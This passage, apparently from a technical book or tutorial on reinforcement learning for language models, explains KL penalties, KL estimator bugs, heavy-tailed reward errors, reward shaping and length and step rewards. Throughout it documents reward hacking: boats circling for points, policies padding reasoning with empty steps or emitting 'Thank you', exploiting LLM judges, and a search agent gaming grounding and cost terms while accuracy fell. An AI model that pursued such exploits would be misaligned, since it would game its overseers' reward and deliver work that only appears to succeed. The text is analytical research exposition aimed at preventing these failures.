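The result also concerns speed in the first few passes. With longer training, the true quality under the learned proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, consistent with the gold-model curves. The reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's own answers trained the policy slowly and also tended to cause overoptimisation. In another experiment with four public reward models, the best one depended on the policy. A benchmark score is therefore not enough to choose a reward model. A better test is to sample answers from the policy about to be trained, have people compare them, and check how often the reward model agrees with those people and how widely its scores vary.

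## The penalty for leaving the starting model

The remedies so far try to reduce the reward model's errors. The KL penalty instead limits how far the policy can move towards them. Its effect is very sensitive to the coefficient $\beta$ and to programming choices that look harmless.

### The policy that the penalty aims at

For a single prompt, training with the penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

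Because $r(y) = \beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator doesn't add up to one over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

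The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is also the policy used in the earlier example with three answers. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that training with the penalty therefore moves the policy towards one fixed target.

Suppose the reference model gives some answer with a probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above all the others. The formula gives its probability under the best policy:

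| $\beta$ | $e^{10/\beta}$ | Probability of the overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 270,000 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 17 million | 95% |
| 0.5 | 490 million | 99.8% |

Halving $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 turns a rare mistake into almost the only answer, because the penalty for any one answer has a ceiling. A policy that always gives an answer with reference probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/p)$, which is $13.8\beta$ for $p = 10^{-6}$. At $\beta = 1$, that exceeds the answer's 10-point lead in score, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it is only 6.9. The answer reaches half the probability when $\beta$ equals its lead divided by $\log(1/p)$, or 0.72 in this example. Nobody can calculate a safe $\beta$ in advance, because the size of a reward model's worst errors is unknown.

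Real runs stop short of the optimum, $\pi^*$. Ziegler and colleagues compared a small policy with an estimate of $\pi^*$ and found a significant gap after two million rollouts, though longer training closed most of it. Training can only reinforce answers that it samples. If an answer stayed at a starting probability of one in a million, it would appear about twice in two million rollouts. Some errors probably stay harmless for that reason, unless the policy can approach them through more common answers that also score well.

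### The sign-flip accident

A bug showed Ziegler and colleagues what the penalty preserves. They were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so that in effect the two reversals cancelled for the penalty and not for the reward:

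$$-\left(r + \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right) = -r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Training now pushed the policy towards natural language that labellers would rate as low as possible. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep during training and noticed only when the run had finished.

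Without a penalty, a policy trained on a similar sentiment reward produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only style, so they relied on the penalty to prevent this. In the accident, the penalty kept the prose fluent, but it couldn't improve the content because it measures only how improbable a text is under the reference model.

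### Estimating the divergence from samples

Programs can only estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compares three estimates. If $u$ is a token's reference probability divided by its probability under the policy, they are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

If a policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the true divergence is 0.144.

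| | First token (0.5 against 0.25) | Second token (0.5 against 0.75) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The average of $k_1$ is exactly right, but its values vary so much that a small batch can give a negative estimate of the KL divergence, which is never negative. The values of $k_2$ vary less, but their average is 12% too high. Schulman formed $k_3$ by adding $u - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages zero under the policy, so it cancels much of the noise without changing the average.

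Schulman measured the noise in these estimators using two normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, while that of $k_3$ was 1.4 times. At a divergence of 0.5, the ratios were 2 for $k_1$ and 1.7 for $k_3$, so $k_3$ was only slightly less noisy.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that InstructGPT used $k_1$ and DeepSeekMath used $k_3$. It also lists an exact calculation for each position, which sums over the whole vocabulary. This sum removes the noise from sampling the next token but not from sampling the text before it. The estimator in *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* follows the same principle.

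### Penalty in the reward, penalty in the loss

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimate of the penalty is accurate. The parameters affect the average penalty by determining both which tokens the policy samples and the value of the estimate for each token. The correct gradient is the sum of these two effects. Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as PPO does, treats it as a fixed number and makes heavily penalised tokens less likely, which captures the first effect. Adding the estimate to the loss, as GRPO does, means differentiating it for tokens already sampled, which captures only the second.

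For $k_1$ the second effect averages to zero, because $\sum\pi\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\sum\pi = 0$. So $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient, while $k_1$ in the loss adds only noise. Tang and Munos show that $k_3$ in the loss gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which has the two distributions swapped. $k_2$ in the loss gives the correct gradient, although it is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

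*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with an answer check as the reward and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. The table lists the results next to the gradients from the two-token example. Each gradient is the rate at which the penalty rises with the first token's probability, so a positive gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

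| Estimate and placement | Gradient when the policy gives the first token 0.5 | Gradient when it gives 0.9 | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward (correct) | 1.10 | 3.30 | stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.10 | −3.93 | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 1.00 | 7.22 | stable |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 1.10 | 3.30 | not tested |

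The arithmetic suggests that $k_3$ in the reward is so destructive because it hardly restrains the policy near the reference model and pushes it further away once it has drifted. When the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.9, the second token's probability has fallen from 0.75 to 0.1, and $k_3$ is 4.49 for the second token but only 0.56 for the first. Each time the policy samples the second token, the larger penalty makes that token rarer still. Shah and colleagues themselves attribute the collapse to the high bias and variance of the gradient.

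GRPO usually puts $k_3$ in the loss, which was stable but gave worse models. At $\beta = 0.05$, putting $k_1$ in the reward instead improved Qwen's scores by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. It is hard to say why Qwen improved more on science and Llama more on mathematics.

These experiments used a reward with few errors to exploit, and the swapped divergence may matter more with a learned reward. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy under the swapped divergence as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the one-in-a-million example at $\beta = 1$, this policy gives the overrated answer 90% of the time, compared with 2.2% under the ordinary penalty. The swapped divergence mainly penalizes a policy for no longer giving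 the reference model's usual answers, and giving them 10% of the time avoids most of the penalty. This calculation holds for one-token answers. In longer answers, a penalty in the loss also ignores how each token affects the divergence of the text that follows, and Tang and Munos show that $k_3$ then doesn't correspond to any divergence between whole answers.

Using $k_3$ in the loss also causes problems when a token has become much less likely than it was under the reference model. At a hundredth of its reference probability, the gradient pushes the token back up with a weight of 99. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on one of DeepSeek's large models, describes these unbounded weights as a source of noisy updates and unstable training. To fix this, DeepSeek multiplies $k_3$ by the probability ratio. Differentiating the product restores the missing first effect and reduces the weight to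 $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same correction.

The ratio also corrects for samples that an earlier version of the policy wrote. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that without such a correction, $k_3$ estimates neither divergence on tokens from any other source. The exponential in $k_3$ causes more trouble when a program applies $k_3$ to a whole answer, because differences in log-probability add up over the tokens. For a difference of 10, $k_3$ is about 22,000 and $k_2$ is 50. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses $k_2$ for this reason and finds that training with it is stable on Sudoku puzzles.

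### When reward errors have heavy tails

Even a correctly programmed penalty can fail if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the learned reward as the true quality of an answer plus an error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$, as it does for a power law. Their main theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from that model, some policy has an average reward above the target and a divergence below the limit.

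The proof has the policy give answers that score above some threshold $t$ slightly more often. To gain 10 points on average, it needs a share of about $10/t$ of such answers. The table compares the KL divergence this takes when the reference model's chance of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is $e^{-t}$:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
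|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain incurs almost no penalty. In the last row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 are what the reference model would have written, so average quality barely changes while the average reward rises by 10. No value of $\beta$ prevents this. The sum $Z$ in the formula for the best policy is infinite, so the formula no longer defines a policy.

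The argument requires heavy-tailed errors and a true quality that is not heavy-tailed, but it does not require the errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring counterpart for errors that are independent of quality. If both errors and quality have light tails and quality has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ can raise the true quality without bound.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring one was only 1.9 points above the average answer, and it was so improbable that producing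 it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

So the condition probably doesn't hold for reward models like these, although a stronger search might find worse errors. Strictly speaking, it can't hold for any reward with an upper limit, including an answer check that returns 0 or 1. It is a more serious concern for heavy-tailed rewards such as trading profits. Clipping those rewards would make the theorem inapplicable, but a trading agent would then be penalized no more for an enormous loss than for one at the clipping limit. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

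Light-tailed error doesn't make a reward safe either, because the theorem for light-tailed error also requires the error to be independent of true quality. Suppose true quality is normally distributed, and the reward model is noisy for middling answers but exact for very good and very bad ones. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores all go to middling answers whose errors happen to be large and positive, so selecting strongly for reward doesn't improve quality. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence of this sort explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

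### Setting the penalty, moving the reference and doing without

The simplest choice is a constant $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They noticed, however, that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ as they went:

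$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\left(1 + 0.1\cdot\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\right)$$

The penalty coefficient $\beta$ changes by at most 2% per update, so it takes at least 35 updates to double. The divergence targets were 10 for positive continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones. A target makes runs easier to compare, but it does not guarantee good behaviour, because a policy can reach the same divergence by giving better answers or by exploiting a reward shortcut. An adaptive $\beta$ also falls whenever the divergence is below the target, even if the reward model is already wrong about the answers.

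Another approach, a *reference reset*, keeps $\beta$ unchanged but replaces the frozen reference model with the current policy, then continues training. If each stage reached its optimum, every reset would multiply the probabilities by another $e^{r/\beta}$, and $k$ stages would have the same result as one stage at $\beta/k$. A single reset at $\beta = 1$ would then raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer from 2.2% to 99.8%. Like PPO's clip, a penalty with resets therefore limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can move in total.

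In practice, training stages end well before the optimum, so the path the policy takes can still affect the result. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets improved results on Reddit summaries and led the policy to regions where the reward changed less steeply and the reward model was more accurate.

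Ackermann and colleagues note that teams including the makers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo drop the penalty for verifiable rewards. The best argument for doing so comes from the same formula that explains why the penalty is useful, because the penalty limits rare discoveries as well as rare errors. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the penalty still solves it only 2.2% of the time. If the answer check is reliable, this limit has no benefit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different strengths. Shah and colleagues likewise found that lower $\beta$ gave higher scores in their two stable arrangements.

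The case for keeping the penalty is strongest when the samples come from an out-of-date policy. When Shah and colleagues trained this way on an arithmetic puzzle, training was unstable without a penalty, and a correctly placed penalty with $\beta$ as low as 0.005 stabilized it. Programs that check answers can also have flaws. A rule-based reward often gives credit for the right format, and Ackermann and colleagues describe policies that optimize for format at the expense of the mathematics.

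Rewards from a language model acting as judge are even riskier. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with access to the correct answers. The policy learned to exploit the judge's errors, and true accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm rose at the same time, a warning sign that isn't always present in overoptimisation. They propose penalising the size of the gradient instead of the KL divergence, on the theory that exploitable errors tend to be narrow peaks in the reward. This prevented the collapse, and in training on human preferences it also achieved a higher GPT-judged win rate than a KL penalty. However, their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens, and the penalty doesn't protect against a reward model that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

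## How hand-written and modified rewards go wrong

A hand-written reward has none of the estimation errors of a learned reward model, but it can still reinforce the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course, although most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. OpenAI had included the game in a benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race.

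Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on part of each lap and no penalty on the rest.

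Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and entering the goal gives 100. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. Riding straight from the first position to the goal earns 106. But a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

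### Bonuses that cancel out

The slides explain a paper of the same name by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), which generalises this repair. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and add the following to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$ as usual, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

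$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot change the state it starts from, so the bonus shifts the expected total of every policy by the same amount. The best policy therefore remains the best, and nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

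Suppose a language-model agent earns 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for every tool call. A right answer after three calls earns 1.3, while a wrong answer after twenty earns 2.0. To apply the theorem, let the potential be 0.1 times the number of calls so far, with $\gamma = 1$. Each call still adds 0.1, but the last step of the episode drops the potential from $0.1n$ to zero, which subtracts everything the $n$ calls added. The total is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program has to make this deduction however the episode ends. If it skips the deduction when a rollout hits the length limit, an agent can keep its bonuses by never finishing.

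In GRPO such a bonus has no effect at all, because GRPO uses only the total for each rollout. In PPO it can change which tokens get the credit. With the bonus, the term that generalised advantage estimation adds up becomes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\big[V(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\big]$$

This is what PPO would compute without any bonus if the critic's predictions were $V + \Phi$ instead of $V$. So the bonus helps early in training if the potential predicts the remaining reward better than the untrained critic does. A count of tool calls is a poor potential, because it predicts success only from the number of calls. Once the critic has adapted, its predictions are lower by $\Phi$, and the advantages are the same as without the bonus. The course notes *Reward Shaping* also derive this result.

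The theorem only concerns which policy is optimal, and real training runs stop short of that policy. If a misleading potential makes a good approach rare early in training, the policy may stop sampling it and settle on a different one, even though the optimal policy is unchanged. The theorem also doesn't guarantee stable training. A potential that varies widely from one state to the next adds noise to the advantages until the critic has learned to predict these changes.

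The theorem also helps only if the original reward is correct. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat race as a case where the bonuses were not based on a potential. That fits what the agent did, but the game's points were the agent's whole reward. If OpenAI had made them cancel out, the agent would have had nothing left to learn from, so someone would first have had to write a reward for finishing the race.

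### Penalties on length

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens for problems that need a few hundred, so developers add a term to the reward that favours short answers. The term is meant to change the best policy, which puts it outside the theorem. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied how this goes wrong. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, using groups of 16 answers and 1,200 training steps. The main comparison used the reward

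$$r = c + 0.3\,c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) - w\,(1-c)\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L$ is the maximum, 8,192. (There was also a reward of 1 for using the right format.) The second term is a bonus for short right answers. The third, with weight $w$, applies to wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, and the average answer length in tokens. Before training, the figures were 88.8% and 5,553.

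| Weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, one run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 87.6%, 2,912 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

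All three runs with a positive weight collapsed, as did one of the other two. Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers almost inevitably leads to collapse, whereas runs whose reward favours brevity only in right answers collapse by chance.

One reason to doubt this is that their analysis assumes a longer wrong answer gets a lower reward, but the printed formula gives it a higher one. At a weight of 0.1, the formula subtracts 0.088 from the reward for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and only 0.002 for one of 8,000. The results fit the printed formula better than the analysis, because up to step 600 the answers were longer when the weight was larger, and the run with a weight of 0.10 collapsed last. But this pattern may be chance, since at step 400 the two runs with no penalty differed in answer length by 1,900 tokens, more than the three penalised runs did.

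The failed run without a penalty also followed nearly the same course as the run at 0.01 and ended with lower accuracy. A weight of 0.01 may therefore have had no effect. All five runs shared the bonus for short correct answers, which could have caused all the collapses.

Lee and colleagues also compared other rewards, and counted collapses in all eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers, against one in six of the others. They include the published method GRPO-LEAD among the eight, but the formula they print for it gives every wrong answer −1, whatever its length. By that formula, it belongs with the methods that reward brevity only in right answers, and it fell to 55.8%. A simpler reward, $c - 0.3\,\ell/L$, penalises long wrong answers and fell to 68.0%, but it penalises long right answers equally, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

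Their own method rewards brevity only in correct answers. It compares length with a recent average for correct answers instead of a fixed maximum, and it reduces the bonus whenever accuracy drops by more than two points. After 1,200 steps the model had 88.4% accuracy and used 62% fewer tokens than at the start, although accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Reducing the bonus when accuracy drops is a sensible precaution whatever the cause of the collapse, but the evidence for it comes from one small model, with 48 GPU-hours per run and mostly one run per reward. Training on accuracy alone also shortened the average answer by 26% by step 1,000, with no loss of accuracy.

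### How group normalisation enlarges small terms

Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only in the length term. They claim that as the lengths become more alike, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages grow without limit.

When two answers have rewards $a > b$, each reward differs from their mean by $(a-b)/2$. The standard deviation is also $(a-b)/2$, so the advantages are always +1 and −1 and do not diverge. Lee and colleagues state this value in their own proposition before claiming that the advantages diverge, which would require the standard deviation to shrink while the difference stayed fixed. In a group of $G$ answers, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 3.87 for a group of 16.

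Dividing by the group's standard deviation can still amplify a small reward term. At a weight of 0.01, a difference of 100 tokens changes the reward by about 0.0001. In a group of two wrong answers, that difference produces advantages of +1 and −1, the same as in a group with one right answer and one wrong one. The weight cancels out in the division, so reducing it does not help in such a group until the reward differences are as small as the constant that programs usually add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. But in a group with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is around 0.4 or 0.5, so small terms stay small.

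How often this matters depends on how hard the problem is. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in 2.8% of groups. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 are right in 44% of groups, and only the bonus for brevity makes their rewards differ. Qwen3-1.7B already solved 88.8% of the test problems before training. If the training problems were about as easy for it, the bonus on right answers could dominate an update much more often than the term on wrong answers could.

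The same arithmetic applies to format rewards. An answer checker has to find the answer before it can grade it, so many developers add a small reward for putting the answer between the expected tags. Suppose this reward is 0.1, and one of four wrong answers has the right tags. The tagged answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if it had been the only correct answer. On problems the model cannot yet solve, GRPO therefore reinforces the format as strongly as it would reinforce a correct solution. This is useful for the first few updates but a distraction afterwards, because it equally reinforces any wrong approach that happens to come with the right tags.

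Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so a small reward term stays small in every group. Without the division, the tagged answer would have an advantage of 0.075. Lee and colleagues used standard GRPO in all their experiments, so their results don't show whether this change would have prevented the collapses.

### Rewards for single reasoning steps

A right-or-wrong reward at the end of a long solution doesn't show which steps were good. A *process reward model* is a network that scores every step. Such models work well for choosing among finished solutions, but using the sum of their scores as a training reward repeats the mistake of the boat race, because a policy can raise the sum by writing more steps.

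Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (a different team from the one behind the gold-model experiment), tested this with PPO. To label a step for training the process reward model, they had a language model continue the solution from that point eight times, and counted the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. They then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a reward of 5 for a right answer plus the sum of the step scores, each at most 1. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems:

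| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed step scores | 11.2% after one pass over the data |
| Right answers and normalised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| Right answers and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Right answers and differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Right answers, with clipping and differences | 31.4% |

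When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the model filled its answers with short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93, and eventually steps of one word or an emoji. The later steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they still increased the sum because their scores were positive. The total return was 146, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

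Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Every step's reward is then zero or negative, so padding can no longer raise the total. The other fix gives each step the difference between its own score and the next step's score, and drops the score of the final step. The sum telescopes, leaving only the first step's score. This resembles potential-based shaping, except that the policy writes the first step and can still influence its score. It can gain at most 1 that way, much less than the 5 it gets for a right answer.

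Gao, Xu and colleagues also tested alternatives on artificial solutions with repeated sentences or steps. Dividing the total reward by the number of steps, or subtracting a fixed amount per step, could still give a repetitive solution a higher return than the correct one. The clipped differences avoided this problem, but across six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they changed accuracy on MATH by only −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

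Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, score a solution by its worst step instead, in a method called PURE. Up to and including the worst step, every step gets the worst step's score as its return, and the steps after it get zero. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, the last being a mistake. With summed rewards, the returns from each step onwards are 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, so training makes the first two steps more likely although the solution failed. With PURE all three returns are −0.5. (Both calculations leave out the baseline.)

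In the experiments, the high-scoring early steps were usually planning, and the low-scoring later ones were attempts at the solution. A policy trained on the sum of step rewards learned to plan without ever solving anything. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with sums collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. The worst-step rule kept training stable for more than 200 steps and reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training with an answer check. It matched the answer check's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps.

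Taking the minimum of the step scores did not end the exploitation. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so padding no longer helps, but leaving steps out can raise it. Around step 270, the policy began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these answers high scores because it reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more will follow. In an earlier version, a per-step baseline put longer solutions at a disadvantage, and the policy learned to write everything as one very long step. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists both too few steps and meaningless repetition among the common forms of reward hacking in reasoning models.

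Cheng and colleagues got their most stable results by combining step rewards with a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems. The average score rose to 53.3%, but nearly all of the improvement came from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.4% for step rewards alone and 45.3% for the answer check alone. The evidence that the combination prevents the empty answers is stronger than the evidence that it helps the model solve more problems.

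Even the mixture failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards. At step 361 of that run, some long and highly repetitive answers passed the answer check for the first time, and by step 365 training had collapsed. They tried to mark such answers wrong with a detector for repeated text, but the policy learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

### Paying extras only for correct answers

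A policy can collect extra rewards without doing the task, and one remedy is to withhold those rewards from wrong answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists one such method for writing code, Posterior-GRPO, which makes its reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program.

The most detailed description of the failure and the repair comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The book is one practitioner's account of mostly single runs on a few GPUs, so its numbers are better for illustrating failures than for ranking methods. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching an index of Wikipedia. A reward for correctness alone levelled off below a published 3-billion-parameter agent, so Verma added terms for the behaviour that a good search agent should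 show:

| Part of the reward | Sign | What the program measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | + | word overlap between the answer and the reference answer |
| Grounding | + | how much of the answer appears in the retrieved passages |
| Cost | − | number of tool calls |
| Redundancy | − | similarity between queries |
| Validity | − | malformed tool calls |

The total reward was a weighted sum, so an answer could earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties without being right. At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, about 88% of answers were grounded, and the agent made about one query per question, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, with answers reaching the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

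The repair multiplies the extra terms by a gate that depends on correctness. If $f$ is the correctness score, between 0 and 1, the new reward is

$$r = f + f\,\sigma(f)\times(\text{grounding} - \text{penalties})$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $f = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect answer. An on-or-off gate would also block the exploit, but Verma preferred a smooth one so that a nearly correct answer still earns something for being grounded.

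Verma credits the gate with stopping the exploitation, and later tests partly support this. A run with only the correctness score collapsed into endless tool calls, and Verma stopped it at around step 600. A run with all five terms but no gate did not collapse this time, but it did worse than the gated version. The extra terms therefore seem to have prevented one kind of collapse, and the gate seems to have improved the results. The later set-up also included a method for controlling entropy, which may explain why the ungated run did not collapse. The tests of individual terms are incomplete. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory at step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost term at around step 250, and the run without the redundancy term had not started.

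The measurements are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma could not explain this 7.7-point difference, which is larger than the drop from 26.8% to 19.9% that revealed the exploitation. The mechanism is still convincing because it follows from the form of the reward, but the size of the effect is unknown.

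Verma's version of the gate also multiplies the penalties, so a completely wrong answer incurs no penalty for redundant searches or malformed calls. As a result, nothing discourages the agent from searching endlessly on questions it can't answer. The gate also can't help a model that is never right, because it blocks every extra term and leaves no reward. Verma therefore recommends training on demonstrations, partial credit or easier questions before introducing a gate.

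Verma gives the same advice about format rewards, which rose in earlier experiments while accuracy stayed at zero. Giving the format reward only when the answer is right prevents this. But the reward then no longer does what most people add it for, which is to get an untrained model to write something the answer check can read. A short round of training on correctly formatted examples teaches the format without leaving a permanent bonus in the reward.

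### When partial credit helps

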